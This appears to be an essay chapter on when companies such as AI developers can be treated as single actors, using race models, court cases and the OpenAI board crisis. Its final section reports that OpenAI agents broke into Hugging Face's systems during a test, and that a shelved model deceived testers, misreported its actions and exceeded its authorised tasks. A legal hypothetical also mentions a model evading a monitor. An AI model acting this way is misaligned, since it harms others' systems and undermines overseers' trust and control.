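On 27 October the ExComm had its own attribution problem, because the two letters it was using to work out what "the Russians" wanted might have expressed different people's views, or the same person's view on different days. Khrushchev's first letter seemed personal and the second seemed to be the work of a committee. Bundy suspected that hard-line colleagues had overruled Khrushchev, while Thompson suggested that the Soviet leaders might have misread an Austrian minister's remark as an American signal. In 1987 Bundy and Blight still regarded the difference between the letters as a mystery.

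Observers faced the same difficulty throughout the Cold War. Jost and colleagues note that Jervis saw two rival models of the conflict behind the arguments over firmness and conciliation. In the spiral model, each side arms because it fears the other, so threats make matters worse. In the deterrence model, one side wants to expand and threats restrain it. A new Soviet missile fits either model, so an American hawk and an American dove could attribute opposite goals to the Soviet Union because of it.

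Jervis returned to the question in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (2001), using evidence that had emerged after the Soviet collapse. A security dilemma arises when states that mainly want to be safe make one another less safe by arming. Jervis concluded that the root cause of the Cold War was a clash between two social systems with different ideas of how to order the world, and that a security dilemma made the conflict worse. In his view, the two sides could not both feel secure until Soviet policy changed fundamentally.

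This supports the deterrence model more than many doves would have liked, but it is a judgement about the conflict as a whole and does not show whose fears or ambitions lay behind a particular Soviet decision. Before the invasion of Afghanistan, for instance, Leonid Brezhnev consulted his defence minister, his foreign minister and the head of the KGB. Outsiders who took the invasion as proof of what the Soviet Union wanted were inferring a whole state's goals from the deliberations of a very small group.

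Observers also differ in what they look at. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) uses some 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how Britain judged Nazi Germany's intentions before the Second World War, and how the United States under Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan judged the Soviet Union's. Political leaders relied heavily on their own expectations and on vivid information, such as impressions from personal meetings. Intelligence organisations concentrated on the adversary's weapons because they had the expertise to count them.

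These habits can produce different answers because the two kinds of evidence come from different parts of a divided state. Reagan learned something about the current Soviet leader by meeting Mikhail Gorbachev, whereas the Soviet arsenal reflected many years of decisions by planners, generals and earlier leaders. When a new leader wants to change direction, someone who meets that leader may notice long before the change shows up in a count of missiles.

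Personal impressions can also be disastrously wrong. After first meeting Hitler in 1938, the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain believed he could rely on Hitler's word. Chamberlain had met the right person, since Hitler's view did prevail in Germany, but he had misjudged what that view was.

Advisers in the same government with access to the same reports may disagree. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, saw Soviet intervention in the Horn of Africa as part of a wider expansion, while Cyrus Vance, the Secretary of State, was more inclined to see it as opportunism in a local conflict. A Soviet analyst who asked what "the Americans" thought Moscow was trying to do would have had to choose between these views or wait to see which one Carter accepted.

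### Why these cases became famous

Historians study the missile crisis and *Challenger* partly because people with authority went against well-informed advice when the stakes were enormous. When the leader and most members agree, the modal and prevailing views lead to the same forecast, and historians rarely write books about the decision.

Studying only disputes can make the prevailing view look more useful than it usually is. Suppose an organisation makes 100 yes-or-no decisions. The chief and the majority agree on 90 of them, and the organisation does what they want. On the other 10, the chief wins eight times and the majority twice. An analyst would predict 98 decisions correctly using the chief's view and 92 using the majority's. A historian who studied only the 10 disputes would find that the chief's view predicted eight correctly and the majority's two.

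Choosing cases because they ended in disaster adds a further distortion. If managers overrode their engineers on ten launches, each with a one-in-ten chance of disaster, we would expect about nine of the crews to come home, and no presidential commission would ask who had objected to those launches. Nor would one investigate the launches that engineers managed to stop. We can learn from *Challenger* that managers can override their engineers with terrible results, but not how often managers override them.

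Jost and colleagues reduced this problem by coding every substantive decision in the meetings they found, including routine ones. They still depended on surviving records, and they left out discussions that the president did not attend. Even so, Kennedy's administration alone supplied 124 of the decisions about adversaries that they coded, few of which have received nearly as much attention from historians as 27 October.

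## When an AI developer can be treated as a single actor

Models of an AI race give each player one estimate of the danger and one set of values, even if the player represents a large company or a country. They leave out the kind of argument Kennedy had with his advisers. Before using such a model to forecast what an AI developer will do, an analyst needs some reason to think the developer behaves like its player in the model.

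### Countries, companies and teams

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) call the players "teams". Each team chooses how much care to take, on a scale from 0 to 1, and taking more care slows it down. The team that finishes first avoids a disaster with a probability equal to its level of care. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team maximises one expected utility.

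Later writers disagree about what a team is. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) treats the teams as firms, while researchers at RAND, an American think tank, describe them as countries. The same equations apply either way, but the number of teams may change. In the simplest case, where nobody knows how capable any team is, each team's level of care is μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, e is how much each one minds losing to another, and μ is how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ and e are both 1, a race between two countries has a 50 per cent chance of disaster. If those countries contain five companies between them, and each company decides for itself, the chance is 80 per cent.

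Some recent models are explicitly about companies. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each company decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. In the main scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists. Gan calculates that a common rule on research would extend this to 69 months.

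All three companies in the model face the same chance of a catastrophe at full speed, which Gan sets at 75 per cent in one version and 25 per cent in another. Gan assumes that racing companies use half their computing power for research, and calculates how strong their rivalry must be to make them do so. If the chance of a catastrophe is below about 12 per cent, no level of rivalry in the model leads them to use half. Colleagues who disagreed about the danger would therefore need different explanations for the same use of computing power.

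Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two profit-maximising firms and think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Each firm can race or pause while safety research advances at a steady speed, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. Suppose profits grow by 10 per cent a year when both firms race, and safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. If both firms slow down to match it, each firm's profit growth falls by 5 percentage points, which is worthwhile only if racing carries a risk of disaster above about 5 per cent a year. An executive who put the risk at 2 per cent would therefore oppose even a binding agreement to slow down, while a colleague who put it at 8 per cent would want one.

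Other models are mainly about states. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has two identical players, which it compares to the United States and China. It considers differences in belief between the players, but not within either one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is in nobody's interest, and they usually have a national government in mind.

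### Colleagues who think they are in different games

A RAND model makes it easy to see what happens when colleagues disagree. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most or all economically and militarily important tasks. It assumes that both countries perceive the risks and benefits identically, and that each country's companies follow its national priorities.

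Each country chooses either a baseline strategy or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The winner receives A and the loser receives B. If only one country accelerates, the other still wins with probability x, which is less than one-half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

If both countries keep to the baseline, each expects 0.5A + 0.5B. A country that accelerates alone expects (1 − x)A + xB − c. It therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c by accelerating, and the sign of this number determines which game the countries are in:

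- If (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither accelerated.
- If (0.5 − x)(A − B) is less than c, they are in a coordination game. Each will hold back if it expects the other to hold back, and accelerate if it expects the other to accelerate.

The same arithmetic applies to two companies. Suppose winning is worth 10 more than losing and x is 0.1, so the game changes when c is 4. Three executives at one company agree that the harm from a catastrophe would be 100, but they estimate the chance that accelerating will cause one at 1, 3 and 6 per cent.

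| Chance of catastrophe | c | Gain from accelerating if the rival holds back | Gain from accelerating if the rival accelerates | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 3 | 4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3% | 3 | 1 | 4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 6% | 6 | −2 | 4 | Coordination game |

The three executives work for the same company and want the same things, but they disagree about which game it is playing with its rival. Advising "the company" to build trust with the rival is useful to only one of them. The other two would break an agreement to hold back even if they were sure the rival would keep it, unless breaking it carried a penalty.

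The three executives agree if they all expect the rival to accelerate, because each then gains 4 by accelerating too. Abraham and colleagues assume that one country's acceleration creates the full danger, so a second country's acceleration adds none. The most worried executive will hold back only if they put the chance of the rival accelerating below one-third. An observer who sees the company accelerate therefore can't tell whether its leaders think the danger is small or expect the rival to accelerate.

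The choice would be more informative with a small change to the model, so that a second company's acceleration added as much risk as the first's. The most worried executive would then hold back regardless of what the rival did. Abraham and colleagues mention both this kind of change and differing perceptions of risk as possible extensions, but they have in mind perceptions that differ between countries.

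They also study a repeated version, in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round. Let p be the chance that it does not arrive in the current round, C a company's interim return when both hold back, and F its interim return when it accelerates alone. If both companies commit to one strategy until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

If the chance that AGI arrives in a round is 10 per cent, the three executives need C − F to be above 0.33, 0.11 and −0.22 respectively. If the chance is 50 per cent, those thresholds become 3, 1 and −2. The gaps between them are now nine times as wide, although nobody has changed their mind about the danger. Colleagues who work together happily while AGI seems distant may therefore find it much harder when they think it is close.

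### Informed and rational states

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states would not face a prisoner's dilemma in a race to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. They start by assuming, as people who favour racing usually do, that ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival.

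Katzke and Futerman argue that under these assumptions, a race could provoke a war, end in loss of control of the ASI, or give whoever controlled it enough power to destroy democracy at home. Each state would therefore prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. They call this a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as RAND's coordination game. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too.

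Abraham and colleagues leave the size of c open, whereas Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts the usual case for racing must also accept that racing is extremely dangerous. Their argument is strong against one person who believes that ASI would be overwhelmingly powerful but easy to control. It is weaker against a government in which one official may expect a decisive advantage and another may fear losing control. Neither official is inconsistent, and the government has no single set of beliefs to criticise.

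Their example depends on whose estimate the state uses. They imagine that the United States puts the chance of losing control of ASI at 10 per cent, and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build ASI if the United States does not. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build ASI. But an official who put the chance of losing control at 30 per cent would decide against building it. Assuming that the United States is rational and well informed doesn't determine which estimate it uses.

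### Four conditions

An analyst can still treat a particular AI developer as a single actor, but has to show that it behaves like one. The competing accounts of organisational goals suggest four conditions for this.

A recognised decision unit must be able to commit the company. This follows from the case for using the prevailing view, because an estimate of risk guides a company only if the people who hold it can direct its money, staff and computing power. Observers must be able to identify the unit before it decides, or they are relying on hindsight. The unit may extend outside the company. If a chief executive cannot train the next model without an investor's money, and the investor can refuse, neither can commit the company alone.

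People who disagree with the unit still have to carry out its decisions. Sceptics such as Cyert and March point out that employees have their own aims, and in Jo's agency a subordinate's choice can stand because overruling it is too much trouble. A safety team may do a test badly if it thinks the test is pointless, and a product team may find a way round a delay it thinks is absurd.

AI developers may be unusually hard to treat as single actors. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) notes that skilled AI workers have bargaining power because they are scarce and in high demand. In 2018, Google employees pressed the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a US Department of Defense project. If employees can reverse a decision by threatening to leave, they are effectively part of the decision unit, and an analyst has to study their views as well as the chief executive's.

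Krasner's condition is that the company's ranking of aims must survive changes of staff and circumstances. This separates the company's aims from those of its present leaders. Departures can test whether the condition holds. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) lists several senior people who left OpenAI in 2024, including Jan Leike, who had co-led its research on controlling superhuman AI, and Mira Murati, its chief technology officer. If a company makes the same trade-offs before and after such departures, its ranking probably does not depend on the people who left. An analyst should be more careful if the company becomes more consistent afterwards, because it may have kept only the people who agreed with one another.

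Finally, the company's conduct must change as the goal predicts when the payoffs change. Otherwise the supposed goal may only describe what the company happened to do. For example, a company may look cautious when it rejects products only because ten people must approve them. In the RAND example, halving the first-mover advantage to 5 would lower the switching point from 4 to 2. A company led by the executive who puts c at 3 would then hold back if it expected its rival to do so, whereas a company determined to win regardless of the consequences would not.

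This test is uninformative when a company expects its rival to accelerate, because all three executives would then accelerate with an advantage of either 5 or 10. Decisions that affect the race less, such as how carefully to guard against theft or whether to give an AI system access to internal networks, may reveal more about how much risk the company accepts.

Competition can also change a company's conduct for reasons that have little to do with its values. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development, which carried a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Their unsafe choices reflected early habits, their opponents' choices and fear of falling behind, as well as their attitudes to risk. A developer that becomes less careful after a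 rival overtakes it may therefore have the same goal and estimate of the danger as before. However, the experiment is a better guide to individuals than to companies, because no participant had to persuade a colleague. The players in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which extends a similar game to more than two "companies", also have no colleagues.

A company may meet all four conditions for some decisions but not others. Its chief executive might control product releases but let research teams choose their own projects. It would then make sense to say the company has a goal about releases, but not about research.

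### What each purpose requires

An observer rarely needs all four conditions to hold. Which ones matter depends on whether the observer is forecasting a product launch, negotiating a safety agreement or assigning responsibility for an accident.

| Condition | Prediction | Bargaining | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decision unit can commit the company | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Dissenters carry out its decisions | Not needed | Needed | Needed, unless the complaint is poor supervision |
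| The ranking survives changes | Needed for long forecasts | Needed if nothing else makes the agreement last | Not needed |
| Conduct responds to costs as the goal predicts | Needed | Needed | Not needed |

Predicting a company's behaviour requires only that the behaviour follow a reliable pattern. A company in which ten people must approve every release may be very predictable, even if none of them can make commitments on its behalf and they never agree on why they refuse releases. The forecaster still needs to know how the pattern will change when costs change, and whether it will continue under the next chief executive.

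Anyone negotiating with a company needs someone there who can make a promise and get the company to keep it. If a rival offers to delay its next model in return for the same delay, a chief executive who accepts but cannot stop the research teams has offered nothing of value. The company must also respond to offers, or there is no point in making them. But its ranking of outcomes does not have to be permanent, because a contract or an inspector can keep an agreement going after the people who made it leave.

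Blame usually concerns a past decision, so a company can deserve blame for one reckless release even if the chief executive who ordered it resigned the next day. The decision must have been the company's, not that of an employee who ignored instructions. If the company made it easy to ignore instructions, it may deserve blame for that instead.

Assigning blame also requires knowing what the decision-makers believed or should have found out, which is not one of the four conditions. An executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent may be careless or mistaken, but is not knowingly accepting a 6 per cent risk. Anyone assigning blame has to take that difference into account, even though a forecaster can ignore it if they predict the executive's actions correctly.

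### How courts decide who counts as one

Courts have had to decide when several people or companies count as a single actor, and their answers depend on what the law is for. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law, forbids only agreements between separate actors that unreasonably restrain trade, so a company acting alone cannot break it.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984) involved a steel company, Copperweld, and its wholly owned subsidiary, Regal. The two companies had tried to obstruct a new competitor, and a warning letter from Copperweld led a supplier to cancel the competitor's equipment order. A jury found that the two companies had conspired, and awarded damages that came to about $7.5 million once tripled, as antitrust law requires.

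The Supreme Court reversed the decision five to three. The majority compared a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary to a team of horses under a single driver. The parent could take full control at any moment, so it did not matter how closely it supervised the subsidiary. The majority also said that officers of one firm "are not separate economic actors pursuing separate economic interests".

The reverse problem arose in the U.S. Supreme Court case *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010). The league's 32 teams had formed a company to license their logos, and it gave Reebok an exclusive ten-year licence to make hats for all of them. American Needle lost its own licence as a result and sued. The league argued that it and the teams were a single entity when they licensed logos. The Court unanimously disagreed, because the teams had separate owners and managers and could have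 competed to sell licences.

The justices asked whether an agreement joined independent centres of decision-making, whatever the legal form. This test resembles the condition that a recognised unit can commit the company, but it is easier to pass. Under *Copperweld*, a parent's power to overrule its subsidiary counts even if the parent rarely uses it. The boss in Jo's agency also has such a power but often does not use it. An AI laboratory and the technology company that wholly owns it would therefore count as one actor in antitrust law, even if an analyst had to study them separately to predict what the laboratory would do.

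The three executives who disagree about catastrophe would also count as one actor, because they work for the same economic interest. The Court was concerned with competition, so it had no reason to require them to agree about risk. Several AI developers that agreed to slow down would remain separate actors, even if they sincerely shared a goal, and a court could examine whether their agreement restrained trade unreasonably.

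Criminal courts often have to decide what a company knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had failed to report the withdrawals as the law required. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. An appeals court approved this instruction, which became the best-known statement of the collective knowledge doctrine.

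The doctrine stops a company from escaping responsibility by dividing information among its staff. Suppose one engineer knows that an AI model can evade a monitoring system, another knows that a product relies on that system alone, and a manager knows that the product goes on sale tomorrow. Under the doctrine, the company knows it is about to sell a product without a working safeguard, although none of the three knows it.

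Critics object that adding up innocent pieces of knowledge can produce a guilty mind that nobody has. They also point out that the evidence against the bank included signs of deliberate indifference, so the case may not support convicting a company whose staff only failed to talk to one another. In 2010 a federal appeals court refused to let the government use collective knowledge to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims for payment.

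Adding up knowledge works even less well for disagreements about risk. Employees can know different facts without contradicting each other, but if one puts the chance of an accident at 2 per cent and another at 40 per cent, the company cannot believe both. A prosecutor could say that the company knew someone was worried, but to say that it knew the risk was 40 per cent, the prosecutor would have to explain why that employee's estimate was the company's.

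The legal scholar Elise Bant proposes looking for a company's intention in its systems, policies and practices instead of in the minds of its staff. If a company keeps running a process that predictably produces a certain result, Bant would treat the process as evidence that the company intends that result. This is close to French's view that a company's rules and policies can make a decision the company's own.

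In *Productivity Partners v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), a training college had dropped two checks that protected people from enrolling by mistake or running up debts for courses they were not taking. The High Court of Australia held that the college's conduct was unconscionable. Some of the judges drew on Bant's approach, but the court did not adopt it as a general test of what a company intends. The court also held the college's acting chief executive and its parent company liable for knowing involvement, and relied on the executive's knowledge to establish the parent's. The judges did not have to choose between examining systems and examining people, because both led to the same conclusion.

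Applied to an AI developer, Bant's approach would focus on the release process. A company that releases every model unless someone proves it dangerous has a different policy from one that requires proof of safety, even if their staff hold identical opinions. The release process is useful evidence for assigning blame, and often for prediction. But a process can be a leftover that nobody has reviewed, or a compromise whose effects nobody wanted. An inference about the company's intentions would be much stronger with evidence that its leaders saw the results and kept the process.

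### Charters, safety frameworks and pledges

AI developers publish a good deal about their aims, but these documents don't settle what their goals are. A charter is good evidence of what its writers were willing to say in public, and sometimes of what they agreed on. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes the concern in OpenAI's Charter about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". All three executives in the RAND example could sincerely endorse that statement, including the two who would accelerate even if the rival held back. The statement shows that the company has expressed a worry, but not how much it would give up because of it.

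Gilbert might accept that such a charter states the company's own belief if its members had jointly committed themselves to it. Lackey would ask whether the people with authority believed it. Lackey's question is more useful for forecasting, although a charter can still affect the outcome if employees use it to argue against a decision.

A safety framework sets out what tests a developer will run on its models and what it will do about the results. This is better evidence than a charter, because it describes a decision rule and may set thresholds before anyone knows which product will reach them. An observer can check whether the company stops when a model crosses a threshold. But if the chief executive can overrule the test or rewrite the threshold, the framework is closer to advice, and their own estimate of the danger may matter more.

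Even if everyone follows a framework, that does not show what they believe. A company might test for dangerous abilities because its leaders fear a catastrophe, want to meet customers' expectations, or want to discourage regulation. These motives would lead to the same tests today, but to different decisions if customers stopped expecting the tests.

A signed pledge shows that someone with authority thought signing was worthwhile. On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, the accord commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits, but sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. Signing it is therefore not evidence that a company is willing to slow down. Gan also calculates that the accord would leave the incentive to race unchanged, although the audits could reduce the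 risk in other ways.

A company's signature on a pledge is stronger evidence that it puts safety first if companies with other priorities are less likely to sign. Suppose half of all developers put safety first, and 90 per cent of those would sign. If 80 per cent of the others would sign too, a signature raises the chance that a company puts safety first only from 50 to 53 per cent. If the pledge were more demanding, so that only 20 per cent of the others would sign but 90 per cent of the safety-first developers still would, the chance would rise to 82 per cent.

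Katzke and Futerman describe a public promise as a relatively weak way for a player to commit, because breaking it mainly damages the player's credibility. Suppose breaking a pledge to hold back would lower the company's payoff in the RAND example by 1.5. The executive who puts c at 3 would now keep the pledge if the rival held back, since 3 + 1.5 is more than 4. The executive who puts c at 1 would still break it, and all three executives would break it if they expected the rival to accelerate. The same pledge is therefore more reassuring under one chief executive than under another.

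Verification can help where promises fail, but only if outsiders can see the relevant conduct. Fudenberg and Koh find that mutual restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that breaks the arrangement can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A pledge about released products is easier to check than one about internal research, where a company may have much more to gain by cheating.

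Statements to governments deserve particular caution. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games in which people played the leaders of states and technology companies. It reports that the companies generally stressed safety to governments but often gave it less priority internally. This is weak evidence about real executives because it is the game organisers' account of role-playing. Still, it suggests comparing a company's public statements with how it uses its money and computing power.

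Specific promises make it easier to compare what a company says with what it does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite reports that OpenAI broke a commitment to give 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. If the reports are right, the commitment was a poor guide to the company's conduct. The reports do not show whether its leaders never meant to keep the promise, changed their minds about the danger, or could not make other teams give up the computing power. To distinguish these explanations, an observer would need to know who allocated the computing power and what they were told to do with it.

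## What the conduct of AI developers shows about their goals

OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 and took him back five days later. The episode is a good test of the competing accounts of organisational goals because both sides said they were serving the same mission and each thought the other was endangering it.

### The board, the staff and the mission

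OpenAI began as a nonprofit that aimed to develop AI for the benefit of all humanity. It needed more money than donors would give, so in 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money, under the control of the nonprofit's board. On paper, the mission still ranked above the company. Investors and employees had to accept that the founding charter "always comes first", as Fortune (2023) recounts. In the charter, OpenAI had promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did, and to help that project instead.

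Four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They made Mira Murati interim chief executive, then replaced her within two days with Emmett Shear, a former head of Twitch. *OpenAI’s Unique Setup Led to Governance Debacle, Worker Revolt* (Hood, Hudson and Atkinson, 2023) mentions reports of a disagreement over the ethical use of the technology. But the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a loss of trust in Altman, not concern about product safety or the pace of development.

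The staff responded with a letter telling the directors to reinstate Altman and resign. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* gives an early count of signatures. The total soon reached at least 725 out of about 770 employees, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023). Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* puts it at 737, or almost 96 per cent. The signatories threatened to quit. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had offered Altman a job, and the staff wrote that it had promised them jobs too.

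The best-known remark of the crisis also comes from the letter. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* quotes the staff's complaint that the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". This account comes from the directors' opponents, but the ethicist Ann Skeet, commenting in Fortune (2023), accepted it as the directors' view. The remark follows fairly directly from a charter that ranks the mission above the company, though it does not mean that the directors wanted to destroy OpenAI.

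The board at first stood firm and was ready to test whether employees would really leave, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). By then Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the majority of directors who had removed Altman, had apologised and signed the letter. If he had sided with Altman from the start, the six directors would have split three to three. On 22 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a mostly new board.

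The most common view depends on whom the analyst counts. Most of the directors, who had the formal authority, thought Altman should go, while the staff overwhelmingly thought he should stay. Neither count measures anyone's perception of risk. An employee might have signed because she thought Altman was careful, because she thought the directors were incompetent, or because her shares would be worthless if everyone else left. The 96 per cent signature rate is therefore excellent evidence that OpenAI's staff wanted Altman to stay, but poor evidence of what they thought about the dangers of AI.

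Someone looking for the prevailing view on the Friday would have chosen the directors' view, which no longer prevailed by the following Wednesday. In Hermann and Hermann's terms, the decision unit for this problem was a set of autonomous actors, made up of the directors, the staff and Microsoft. The board alone was never the decision unit, because others could reverse its decision. An analyst could have seen this in advance by asking who could leave and take the work with them, although few people seem to have done so.

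OpenAI's written decision rule gave the directors the power to dismiss Altman, and on French's account the dismissal was OpenAI's own act. But the rule in practice was that the board could not dismiss a chief executive whom the staff would follow elsewhere.

A director who cared only about OpenAI's mission could have voted to remove Altman and then to reinstate him, so the reversal does not prove that OpenAI ranked its survival above its mission. Suppose she valued OpenAI under a new chief at 10, OpenAI under Altman at 4, and the staff doing the same work at Microsoft, beyond the nonprofit's control, at 1. If q is the chance that the staff really leave, holding out has an expected value of 10(1 − q) + q, or 10 − 9q, which exceeds 4 only if q is below two-thirds. As more staff signed the letter threatening to leave, her estimate of q could have passed that point without any change in what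 she wanted. Destroying the company might have been consistent with the mission if it had stopped a dangerous project, but in this case the project would mostly have continued at Microsoft.

The week therefore does not show that OpenAI consistently put either its mission or the company first. It does give some support to the narrower claim that the aim of building advanced AI did not depend on which side won, or even on OpenAI's survival, since the staff were threatening to continue the same work elsewhere.

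### The purpose of OpenAI in court

The argument about OpenAI's purpose continued after Altman returned. In 2025 a group of former employees and independent experts asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block a plan to restructure the company, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reported. OpenAI then dropped the part of the plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. Later that year it turned its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests.

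An analyst who uses decision rules would ask who can now overrule whom at OpenAI. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, has a Safety and Security Committee on its board that oversees decisions about dangerous models, so people whose job is to put the mission first still have some authority. But the board also had such authority in November 2023, and it could not enforce its decision to dismiss the chief executive. It will be unclear how much the new arrangement matters until the committee and the chief executive disagree about a decision that involves a lot of money.

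Elon Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, asked a court to undo the restructuring. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of turning a charity into a moneymaking business behind his back. According to Ruwitch (2026), he wanted the court to remove both men, dismantle the for-profit company, and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk was suing to slow down a competitor, since he owned a rival developer, xAI.

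Musk lost his case against OpenAI in May 2026. After a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person advisory jury took about two hours to find that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact, and said so much evidence supported the jury's finding that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot" (Fortune, 2026).

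The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* stresses that the jury rejected the claims on procedural grounds, not on their merits, so the court did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. One analyst quoted in The Free Press Journal called that concern "mostly alleviated", which fairly describes the risk to investors but is not evidence about the company's aims. Even a verdict on the merits would have been mainly about what OpenAI's founders had promised Musk and whether they kept their word. Whether a company keeps a promise to a donor does not establish whether it cares about safety.

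### A model held back and a resignation

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 gives better evidence about how it trades safety against speed, because it repeatedly gave up something it wanted. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some training of its most advanced models for two weeks. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

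The next model, Astra, also tested a rule OpenAI had written beforehand. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help counts as "Critical" and needs stronger safeguards. In early August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical and said the new safeguards were good enough for a release. An outside observer who had read the framework could have predicted the delay but not its length, because OpenAI itself judged when the safeguards were sufficient.

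Later that month OpenAI shelved Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns OpenAI's researchers had raised. In tests, the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. It sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

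In cancelling GPT-6.1's debut, OpenAI withheld a model that was better than its predecessor at some things customers wanted. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the new model was less likely to give up when a task became hard. Jain called the choice a trade-off, and its two sides are closely related because a model that persists with hard tasks may also go beyond its instructions.

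It is harder to say whose view prevailed. Jain announced the decision, but the public record does not identify who made it or who, if anyone, argued for a launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model needs a safety review before it can advance from research to internal use, and from internal use to release. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the conclusions, and the Foundation's committee oversees them. This leaves at least three candidates for the decision unit. The decision rule is clearer, and it puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, whereas at Thiokol on the night before the *Challenger* launch the burden fell on those who wanted to delay.

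Krasner would probably have given the episode only moderate weight, because safety and profit did not clearly conflict. A model that misreports its own work is both dangerous and a bad product. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and its executives were due at the White House the day after the announcement. A company that cared only about its reputation might well have made the same decision. The loss was also temporary. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #195* that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

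David Robinson resigned from OpenAI shortly after the shelving. He had led the writing of the safety reports that the company publishes with each major launch, so he knew its tests unusually well. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought necessary. OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and catching problems earlier in training, and that it paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down.

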